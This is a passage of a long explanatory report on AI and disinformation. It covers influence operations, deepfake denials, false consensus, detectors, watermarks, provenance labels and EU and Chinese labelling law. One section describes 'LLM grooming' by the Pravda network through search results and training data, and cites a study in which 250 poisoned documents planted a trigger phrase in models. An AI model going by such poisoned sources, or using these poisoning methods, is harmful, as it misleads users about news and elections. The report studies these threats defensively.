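Nimmo had already made this point in 2024, when OpenAI published its first ratings. According to KQED, he said AI increases the volume of content and improves translation but does not overcome an operation's main difficulty, which is getting the content in front of people in a way that seems credible.

Fish Food later provided something close to an experiment. One prompt to ChatGPT produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them posted by six different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and was posted by an account with 827 followers. The tweets were worded differently, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the same model wrote both in the same batch, and the number of followers is by far the most likely explanation for the difference in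 views.

AI may still help with distribution, for example by producing writing good enough to get into a real publication. The No Bell operator published articles on African news websites under the name Manuel Godsin, an invented scholar who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. Investigators found this byline on 53 articles. The operation did much better with these sites than on Facebook, where its largest page had about 3,000 followers.

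AI agents can also open the accounts. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, report that Iran, China and groups in Israel used hundreds of agents, built on freely available Chinese models, to open fake accounts on several platforms and coordinate their posts. These campaigns came closer to a working swarm than any of Anthropic's cases. But they were crude, and a new account has no followers whether a person or an agent opens it.

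### Stories that changed the conversation

The yacht story on DC Weekly was one of a series by a Russian network that Microsoft calls Storm-1516. The network has been far more successful than most of the operations in the table. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the network's stories, which is enough for Category Five under Nimmo's definition.

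The reported audience figures are large but hard to interpret. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites a count by NewsGuard, which rates news sites, of 34 false claims about France and Germany with 274 million views since January 2025. That is about eight million views per claim, but one person can account for many views, and fake accounts can inflate the total. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) found that Russian influence operations overtook official state media in 2025 as the largest source of false claims in NewsGuard's database on the war in Ukraine. That comparison doesn't measure how many people saw the claims.

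Researchers at Clemson University found a better way to measure circulation. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two of them, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who also worked on the DC Weekly study. Storm-1516 invented a series of luxury purchases by Zelenskyy and his wife, including a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Posts about Zelenskyy had rarely included words such as "yacht" or "Cartier" before, so the researchers could measure the share of posts about him on X that used them before and after each story appeared. Across 11 stories over a year and a half, such posts averaged about 8 percent of everything posted about Zelenskyy in the week after a story appeared.

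That is a large share for an invented story, but it doesn't show that people believed the story, because posts mocking it would also use the word "yacht". The researchers also chose well-documented stories, so the average may be too high for Storm-1516's output as a whole.

Linvill thinks belief may be the wrong test of Storm-1516's success, because the network mainly wants to change what people talk about. Politicians may then respond to what the public seems to care about. If so, an operation could affect policy without persuading a single voter, and the premise about beliefs and votes is too strict. There would still need to be evidence that a politician acted on the false impression of public concern. Storm-1516 also spread its stories through social media influencers, as a marketing company would, so its success does not show that generating more text is enough to reach people.

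### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Before Moldova's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025, the former Sputnik Moldova editor used Claude to amplify false and defamatory claims about the president, Maia Sandu. Sandu's party kept its majority, but this doesn't prove that the claims had no effect, because the party might have won by more without them.

Meduza lists Hungary, for its April 2026 election, among the countries where Storm-1516 is accused of interference. Vlahčević Lisinski argues that several gaps in European regulation combined in that election. One is that Telegram escapes the strictest EU rules for large platforms, so a story that X has to act against can keep circulating on Telegram. An accusation of interference is evidence that operators were active, but it does not establish how many Hungarians saw their material or changed their vote because of it.

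In mid-October 2026, American officials feared that Russia, China and Iran would use generative AI against the midterm elections, though according to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), it was not yet clear that they were doing so. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims.

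Of the three cases, Talarico's best supports the view that AI changes how claims reach people. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate may receive a false claim without seeing the account that posted it, and may trust the claim more because it comes from a familiar service. But no one has established that AI content changed the result of any of these elections.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

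Unlike the persuasion experiments, a real operation has no control group, because nobody decides at random which voters see its posts. People who follow a pro-Russian Telegram channel probably agreed with much of its content before they joined, so comparing them with other voters would make the channel look more persuasive than it is.

Exposure is also largely hidden. Most people who read a false story don't comment on it, and people may hear it from a friend or a real newspaper without learning where it began. Asking people whether they saw a Russian influence operation would therefore miss much of its audience.

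The likely effects are small as well. If seeing an operation's content raised support for a candidate from 50 to 51 percent, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group, even with randomly assigned groups, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people, or about 157,000 per group. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so an effect could decide a close election and still be too small for any practical survey to detect.

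Nimmo adds that outsiders seldom know what an operation is trying to achieve and usually discover it after it has begun. They may therefore have no record of opinion from before it started. For these reasons, the lack of a measured effect is weak evidence against a small effect but better evidence against a very large one, which ordinary polls would have had some chance of detecting.

### Whether the fears are overblown

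Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the evidence on AI and elections in 2025 and thought it fell well short of justifying the alarm, partly because persuading large numbers of voters is hard with any technology. Nothing in the more recent cases contradicts this. The long conversations that change minds in experiments require people to agree to talk, whereas people can scroll past a fake account's post.

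People who are more worried about influence operations can accept most of this. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion. The DC Weekly study supports the claim about quantity and quality. Few stories spread, but if operators can produce many more without losing quality, they have many more chances to produce one that does.

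The record of failures may also be misleading, because AI companies often catch operations early. Anthropic says it stopped LKM's network before it could build an audience, so the network's low rating reflects only what it had achieved by then. Successful operations may also have gone undiscovered, particularly if they run on downloaded models.

Early detection doesn't explain every failure, though. Some operators had time and plenty of content but lacked people who wanted to share it. Stop News was still posting after its exposure in 2024, but no post on its main X account got more than four retweets. Its videos did better, with about 255,000 views on one YouTube channel, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them or that the press had cited them. Spamouflage had years to find an audience and was still in Category Two in 2024.

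The sceptical position is therefore stronger on AI's effects so far than on its future effects. Nimmo warned in 2024 that operations can fail for years and then suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them. According to Jackson and Hendrix's interview, the US government may since have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor them.

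## Harm to the information people share

Doubts about influence operations concern their power to make people believe particular claims, but fakes can do other damage too. To judge what is true, people rely on recordings, search results, and what others seem to think. AI can make all of these less reliable, or make people trust them less than they should.

### Doubt about true evidence

A deepfake is a realistic but false video, image or sound recording of a real person, made with AI. The existence of deepfakes helps people deny things they really did, a benefit that the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called the "liar's dividend". They argue that once the public knows recordings can be faked convincingly, it has reason to doubt any recording. Someone caught on a genuine video can appeal to that doubt without making a fake or proving that anyone else did. This gives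 supporters who want to believe the denial an excuse to do so. The dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, so warning people about them also helps liars.

This explains why a false denial might work, but politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes existed. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured how much politicians gain from such denials in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician, no longer in office, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some saw no response from the politician. Others read a statement, written by the researchers but attributed to the politician, that called the story false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

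When participants had only read about the scandal, the two statements raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. The statements also raised support among supporters of the other party. When participants had seen the scandal on video, only one of four tests found a benefit, which came from blaming opponents in the November 2022 test.

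Schiff and colleagues also compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial, to test whether the existence of fakes gives liars an extra advantage. The claim of misinformation did better by 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, so calling a story fake may work no better than simply denying it. They point out that plain denials may themselves have become more believable now that people know about fakes, which their experiment could not test.

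People may also trust video less than they did in 2022. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2024 with 182 participants in Germany, most of them students. Each watched real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants who then read a false statement calling the video a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. The researchers suggest that the earlier experiments found little effect partly because participants already knew some of the videos.

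But an apology for being drunk at work would lower almost anyone's rating for leadership, and no group in this experiment saw the politician issue a plain denial or stay silent. The researchers link only about a sixth of the difference in ratings to suspicion that the video was fake. The experiment is good evidence that a false claim can make people doubt a real video, but weak evidence that the claim leaves a politician better off than saying nothing.

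Politicians do use the excuse that a video is AI-generated. In September 2025, a video showed objects being thrown from an upper window of the White House. Bennett (2025) reports in TIME that President Trump told reporters it was "probably AI-generated". Newsday reports that the White House had seemed to confirm the video hours earlier by telling news outlets that it showed a contractor at work. Trump added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." The incident does not show that the excuse works, because he may have been mistaken about the window and little depended on the answer.

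People can doubt real recordings even when nobody is deliberately lying about them. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) describes how rumours that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died spread so widely in March 2026 that he posted a video to prove he was alive. Many people online dismissed a genuine video of him in a coffee shop as a deepfake. In September, a community note, which is a user-written correction on X, called a real video of the actor Mel Gibson fake. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) reports that six detection tools classified the original recording as real and that the media had covered Gibson's remarks.

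WITNESS (2026), an organisation whose experts examine suspected deepfakes, says that about a third of the cases it receives involve authentic material that someone has called AI-generated. People submit material that is already in dispute, so the share among all recordings must be far lower. But disputed recordings are often the ones that matter in an election or a trial. Leaked phone calls may be especially easy to deny, because background noise and poor sound make them hard to authenticate. Neither set of experiments tested a scandal known only from a sound recording.

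### False consensus

Fake commenters can mislead people about what their neighbours think, even if nobody finds the comments persuasive. This matters because people often treat agreement as evidence. Chesney and Citron describe an "information cascade", in which people stop relying on their own knowledge, accept what others seem to have established, and pass it on.

In a simple model, two false voices could be enough to sway a whole town. Suppose the residents speak in turn about whether closing a hospital would be safe, and each has one piece of private information, which is right two times in three. If the first two speakers say that closure is safe, the third has reason to agree even if their own information suggests otherwise, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Since the third would agree either way, the fourth learns nothing from them and faces the same choice, as does everyone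 after that. If the first two speakers were invented, every real resident could end up repeating a view that none of them had evidence for.

Real people are more stubborn than this, and anyone who suspects that some speakers are fake will give them less weight. But experiments show that apparent majorities affect behaviour. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which lines were the same length after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time. They agreed far less often when just one actor gave the right answer. The same was true when participants could write their answers privately, so much of the effect was on what they were willing to say in front of others.

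An experiment published in 2013 by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a setting closer to social media. They gave randomly chosen new comments on a news-sharing site one unearned positive vote. The next reader was about a third more likely to vote for these comments, which ended with scores 25 percent higher on average. Unearned negative votes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them. But voting for a comment takes little conviction, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone's political opinions changed.

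AI makes fake speakers cheaper to produce and more varied. During Hungary's 2026 election campaign, according to WITNESS, people circulated AI-generated street interviews in which supposed ordinary citizens gave their political views. WITNESS thinks networks of accounts can use such interviews to create a false sense of consensus, but it does not measure how far they led Hungarians to misjudge public opinion.

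Fake comments distort small discussions more than large ones. Suppose 100 real people comment on a council's plan, with 40 in favour and 60 against. Adding 50 invented supporters turns a 40 percent minority into a 60 percent majority. Among 10,000 real comments with the same split, the same 50 would raise support only from 40 to 40.3 percent. False consensus is therefore a greater danger in local disputes and specialist forums than in national arguments, where people can also consult opinion polls. Fake commenters still need an audience, but posting beneath a real newspaper's article is easier than attracting readers to a new account.

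### Contaminated search results and chatbot answers

The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, seems to be aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. A NewsGuard audit, copied in the AI Incident Database, counts 150 domains aimed at 49 countries and cites an estimate that they published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. According to Meduza (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, thinks the network's main purpose is to influence AI systems, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

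Such sites can affect a chatbot's answers in two ways. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, so a propaganda page among the results can shape the answer. The developer can prevent this by blocking the site. Developers may also train new models on text that includes these pages, and blocking the site doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 percent of their answers. NewsGuard chose the stories because Pravda had spread them, so the figure is weak evidence of how often chatbots mislead people who ask about ordinary news. Because Pravda copies other outlets, a chatbot might also have repeated some of the stories if the network had never existed.

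Skeptics argue that people overstate how far hostile actors manipulate AI, and that the greater problem is a shortage of trustworthy material on underreported subjects. If a chatbot finds a hundred reliable reports about a battle, one propaganda page should make little difference, but it may find only propaganda on an obscure claim about a laboratory. Even if the problem is confined to such subjects, the harm is less limited than it might seem, because a newly invented story always has few other sources. Until a journalist investigates, the only pages about it may be the operator's own. This may be why Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated the false accusation against James Talarico in October 2026.

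*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, provides the best recent measurement of training data. The lab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains roughly two billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up only one item in 50,000.

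The researchers also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had memorised propaganda. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could complete it. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the archive had saved at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Developers filter the archive before training, which may explain the difference.

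The test could not cover most of Pravda's articles because the network published them after Llama's training data ended in December 2023. Whether newer models have absorbed them is still unknown. A model that can recite an article will not necessarily present its claims as true, and it may be able to recite the fact-checks too. The researchers also used a version of Llama that had not yet had the further training needed to make it a chatbot.

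Research by Anthropic and two British institutes found that as few as 250 malicious documents could compromise a model, which DFRLab cites as a reason for greater concern. In that experiment, the documents taught models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. Changing what a model says about a war is probably much harder, because thousands of other documents describe the same war.

Blocking the Pravda network's sites may also not fully keep its claims out of chatbots' answers, because other sources cite those sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found them cited in Wikipedia articles and X's community notes. Developers can easily exclude the Pravda sites, but few would exclude Wikipedia. A volunteer editor who removes a bad citation from a Wikipedia article may also improve the answers of chatbots that rely on the article.

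### Distrust of accurate news

People may react to fakes by trusting everything less. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what it checks. Fact-checkers choose suspicious claims, so this does not mean that a quarter of what people see is fake, but someone who hears the figure without that explanation might well think so.

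The experiments on politicians' false denials show little sign of a general loss of trust. Schiff and colleagues found that participants who read a claim of misinformation trusted the media about as much as those who saw no response, and 0.12 standard deviations less than those who read an apology. The apology may have raised trust by confirming that the press had been right. Grohmann and colleagues found no clear effect on trust in the media either. Participants who thought the real video was fake tended to trust the media less, but they may have distrusted it already.

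These findings rule out only a large effect from a single false denial. The experiments did not test the effect of hearing such denials regularly for years. Trust in the media also had limited room to fall. In four of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, only 23 to 33 percent of participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media.

Warnings are more worrying. Grohmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that awareness of the threat of misinformation can make accurate information seem less credible. In the earlier experiment on cloned voices, listeners knew that some recordings might be fake, and they also doubted many of the genuine ones.

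A warning can help people tell true stories from false ones or make them more suspicious of both, and it often does some of each. Because most news from established outlets is accurate, even a small increase in suspicion can do more harm than good. Suppose someone reads 1,000 stories, of which 950 are true, and believes 90 percent of the true ones and half of the false ones. If a warning lowers those rates to 80 percent and 30 percent, they believe 10 fewer false stories but also 95 fewer true ones.

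| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True stories disbelieved | 95 | 190 |
| False stories believed | 25 | 15 |
| Total mistakes | 120 | 205 |

The reader now believes a smaller share of the false stories, and the gap between the rates of belief in true and false stories has widened from 40 to 50 percentage points. The warning worked by that measure, yet the reader makes far more mistakes. A study that tests people on equal numbers of true and false stories could therefore make a harmful warning look useful.

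Broad suspicion makes sense for a finance employee, who may lose five minutes by phoning to check a genuine request but can lose the company millions by believing a false one. Someone who stops believing accurate reports about a vaccine or an election gets no such benefit, and can't check those reports with a quick phone call.

### If every covert operation failed to persuade

The liar's dividend would remain even if no influence operation ever changed anyone's mind, because it depends only on people knowing that convincing fakes are possible. They also learn this from films, advertisements and jokes made with AI. General distrust could continue too, and news about failed operations might add to it. Readers who learn that a French firm ran 70 false local news sites have a reason to doubt real local papers, even though hardly anyone read the false ones. Readers would have less reason for doubt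 if reports on an operation's size also included how few people it reached.

Even if the operations changed nobody's opinion, they could create false consensus by misleading people about what others think. Commenters who persuade nobody that the hospital should close could still make opponents of the closure feel outnumbered and keep quiet, and the council could mistake that silence for consent. Contaminated chatbot answers would do less harm in that case, since a false answer matters mainly when someone believes or repeats it. But users would have to check answers they might otherwise have relied on.

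Journalists would face the same problem with every important recording. Chesney and Citron feared in 2019 that news organisations would delay real, disturbing stories while they verified the evidence. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at Citizen Lab, says, "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it." Large newsrooms can pay for that work more easily than a local paper or a citizen with a phone.

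## Detecting and labelling synthetic content

Software that could reliably detect AI-generated content would make verification less exhausting, and labelling every fake might reduce the harm fakes do. How much either would help depends on how much we learn from knowing that AI made something.

### Origin, truth and identity

Someone who doubts a message may be asking whether AI made it, whether it is true, or whether the sender is who they claim to be. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

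A newspaper might illustrate an accurate report about a flood with an AI-generated picture. The report is still true, and the newspaper really did publish it. Someone else, posting under their own name, might say that a genuine photograph of a flood ten years ago shows this morning's flood. That claim is false, although it involves no AI or false identity. The Social Research Center, the Russian front that hired real researchers in Latin America, did use a false identity. An article based on a researcher's own work could be accurate in every detail, but the publisher was lying about who was behind it.

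A detector or an "AI-generated" label addresses only the origin of content. People tend to treat it as evidence of whether the content is true as well, which causes many of the problems with labels.

### Human judgement

The simplest way to detect synthetic content is to look for mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers or a shop sign in no known alphabet. This works less well as developers improve their models, and it was already unreliable for video a few years ago. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which 21.6 percent of participants picked the deepfake out of five videos, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

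People are no better at recognising AI-written text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed some participants a political message written by GPT-4o without naming an author. Only 31 percent thought AI had written it, 39 percent thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The message, like the cloned voices, contained few clues to its origin.

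Experience with AI-generated content helps people spot it, but they still miss some. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), three researchers used to working with such content checked 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Five posts in which they found no clear signs of AI, despite spending a long time on each, turned out to carry an AI label. Some of those labels may have been wrong, but the researchers think they missed the most sophisticated fakes.

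### Statistical detectors

A statistical detector is a program that learns from many genuine and synthetic examples to tell them apart by features people don't notice. In an image, these may be faint patterns the generator leaves in the pixels. In text, one clue is how predictable the words are, since language models favour likely ones. The detector gives each item a score, and its operator sets the threshold for flagging. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine material.

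*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) identifies two persistent weaknesses of image detectors. They often fail on images from generators not represented in their training data, and changes to an image can mislead them. Text detectors have the further difficulty that a short post contains few words to measure, and a person may have rewritten some of them.

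Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose 1 percent of posts are synthetic, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of genuine posts. Among 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and 198 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Of its 293 alarms, 95, or about 32 percent, would be correct.

If *p* is the share of posts that are synthetic, *s* the share of synthetic posts that the detector catches, and *f* the share of genuine posts that it flags, then the share of flagged posts that are synthetic is *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table shows results for the same detector at different values of *p*.

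| Synthetic posts | Correct alarms per 10,000 posts | False alarms per 10,000 posts | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 200 | 5% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 11% | 1,045 | 178 | 85% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

The third row is realistic for some searches. Rijsbosch and colleagues found deepfakes in 43 of 400 posts (11 percent) collected with keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump". A fact-checker who examines only suspicious recordings may be closer to the last row, where alarms are nearly always right. But about one in 20 of the posts the detector clears would then be fake.

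A platform that scans everything is nearer the top of the table. For 90 percent of its alarms to be correct when 1 percent of posts are synthetic, the detector could flag only about 0.1 percent of genuine posts. False alarms waste time, and they may also cause an honest user to lose their account or give a politician a technical basis for denying that a real video is authentic.

According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026. Because this system can make mistakes, creators can remove the labels it applies. They cannot remove labels based on more reliable signals, such as those that a generator puts in the file.

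### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that the generator adds to its output and that software can detect later. An image generator can alter pixels by amounts too small to see. A language model can use a secret key to favour certain words over equally suitable ones. A program with the key can then check whether the favoured words appear more often than chance would explain. Google's watermarking system is called SynthID. Some companies also add visible marks, such as a small logo in one corner.

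An invisible watermark should cause far fewer false alarms than a statistical detector, because genuine material is unlikely to contain the pattern by accident. It can also survive copying. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted AI-generated files and downloaded them again. The platforms had stripped most of the signals, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect their own watermarks.

The main weakness of watermarking is that somebody has to add the watermark. Of the ten popular generators in that test, only three produced files with a SynthID mark. Someone who runs a downloaded model controls the software and can leave the watermark out. Heavy editing can damage the pattern, and rewriting a text replaces the words that carried it. Finding no watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person made the content.

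### Signed provenance records

Provenance is a record, attached to a file, of where it came from and how someone made or edited it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, and works roughly as follows:

1. A camera or program writes down which tool made the file and what edits followed.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if the content does.
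3. It signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key.
4. Anyone can use a matching public key to check the signature, then recalculate the fingerprint and compare the two.

The signature check fails if somebody alters the picture or its record. Unlike the other methods, it can support genuine material as well as expose fakes. For example, if a politician calls a journalist's photographs AI-generated, the journalist can offer the camera's signatures as evidence that they are genuine.

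But a file's provenance record is easy to lose. As Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out, a screenshot of a picture doesn't include it, and platforms that don't support the standard may strip it. Most genuine files have never had one, so a missing record is weak evidence that a file is synthetic. A valid record proves only that the holder of the key signed it, and a camera can correctly record the time and place of a staged scene.

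### What platforms label

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used the ten generators to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted these from an empty account and waited 24 hours. Instagram labelled 14 of the 17 files, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, and YouTube 5 of the 8 videos it received. Overall, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61 percent, although 15 of the 17 files contained signals that free tools could detect. TikTok, for example, missed OpenAI's image and video even though both carried C2PA records.

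These uploads were an easy test because nobody had tried to hide where the files came from. Of the 43 deepfakes that the researchers found with keywords such as "war", only 14 (33 percent) had a platform label. The sample is small, so the true rate for such material could be anywhere from about 20 to 48 percent. The deepfakes in the sample with a view count had a median of 160,000 views, though the researchers collected posts that the platforms were actively recommending, which favours popular ones.

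The figures are still better than those from earlier audits, and more of the labels now come from the platforms instead of the people posting. The easiest improvement would be for platforms to check every file for the standard signals and stop deleting those signals.

### Whether a label changes minds

Labels may have little effect even when readers see them. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, published in PNAS Nexus, 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert did, and told the third nothing about who wrote it.

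About 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. That difference had a margin of error of just under two points, so the label could have removed only a small part of the effect. However, the word "expert" in the label may have made the AI sound more trustworthy than an ordinary label would.

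In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, and half saw a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and made readers less interested in the policy, but did not detectably change their support for it. The difference between these effects may explain why some other studies seem to show that labels reduce persuasion. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, but people can rate an argument as less persuasive and still change their minds because of it.

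Labels have more effect on images that serve as evidence than on written arguments, because an argument's merit doesn't depend on who wrote it, while a picture of an arrest is useless as evidence if the arrest never happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on misleading AI-generated images with 7,579 Americans. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "Manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label hardly changed how willing people were to share or like the posts.

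People may still rely on a video even when they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or, in one experiment, of a vegan influencer admitting to eating meat. Across three experiments, 45 to 54 percent of the warned participants who accepted that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. The people and events were fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. In a follow-up with 1,250 British participants, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, again found that a specific warning reduced a deepfake's influence without removing it.

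A general reminder that deepfakes exist is worse than a warning about a particular video. In one of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, the general reminder also made people less likely to rely on a real confession. The researchers advise against using such reminders.

### Fakes without a label

If readers expect platforms to label synthetic content, they may take a missing label as a sign that content is genuine. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*). Each participant saw six real and six AI-generated images, and in two of the three groups half of the AI images had labels. Participants rated their belief that each pictured event had happened on a scale from 0 to 1. A label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09, while seeing labels on some images raised the ratings of unlabelled ones by 0.019. The increase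 was clear for real photographs, but for unlabelled AI images it was only 0.011, which could be chance.

These figures allow a rough estimate of whether incomplete labelling does more harm than good. If platforms label a third of fakes, average belief in all fakes changes by ⅓ × (−0.09) + ⅔ × 0.019, a fall of about 0.017. Platforms would have to miss more than four-fifths of fakes before the rise in belief in unlabelled fakes cancelled the fall in belief in labelled ones, assuming that the rise stays the same size. But an operator who keeps all their fakes from being labelled still benefits, because belief in unlabelled fakes rises by 0.019.

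Labelling AI images can also lead people to misjudge whether a post is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States judge true and false posts with either AI or human-made images. Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but also made them more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

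Labels are still useful for purposes other than judging truth, such as telling users of a dating app which profiles are synthetic. A platform can use the same signals to recommend mass-produced material less often, and researchers can use them to measure how much of it there is. When an AI-generated picture spreads a dangerous falsehood, it is better to state that the claim is false and give the evidence than to say only that AI made the picture.

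### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency duties, has applied since 2 August 2026. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the AI Omnibus regulation postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer generative systems, to mark the output in a way that software can read. Deployers, the people or organisations that use such systems in their work, must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

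Only the marking requirement was delayed. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that has just passed. Content in circulation before 2 August needs no mark. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June that describes how to comply. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that it will become an important reference point for showing compliance. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers social media platforms. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that it requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks and lists labelling deepfakes as one way to do so, but does not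 directly order them to label anything.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, are broader. As Pawelczyk and colleagues summarise them, they require both visible labels and hidden labels in the file's metadata for text, images, audio and video. They also penalise removing a label or passing off human work as AI-generated. The rules bind AI providers and the platforms that distribute content, and users must declare the synthetic content they publish.

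### Why covert operators escape

Both systems work best on companies that want to stay in business and that regulators can fine. A Russian operator using invented personas has neither concern. If the operator runs a downloaded model, nobody else can add the mark. If they use a commercial chatbot, they can copy the text into a post without the file's metadata.

The EU's disclosure duty also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. This spares ordinary users who share a joke, but it makes an operator's fake accounts look exempt too, because they pose as private citizens.

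China's labelling rules cover services offered to the public in China, but many of the exposed Chinese operations posted on X, Facebook or YouTube, which Beijing blocks. Some of those operations worked for the state that enforces the rules. For example, the people in Chinese law enforcement who reported on a campaign against Japan's prime minister had little reason to fear a penalty for omitting a label.

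Rules are easier to enforce against a commercial operator inside the EU. LKM, the French advertising firm behind about 70 false news sites, would now have to disclose that its articles on public affairs were AI-written, unless a person had reviewed them and someone took responsibility for them. But a regulator would have to discover that the journalists named on the articles were invented and trace the sites to LKM before it could fine the firm.

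## Checks and safeguards that do not depend on spotting a fake

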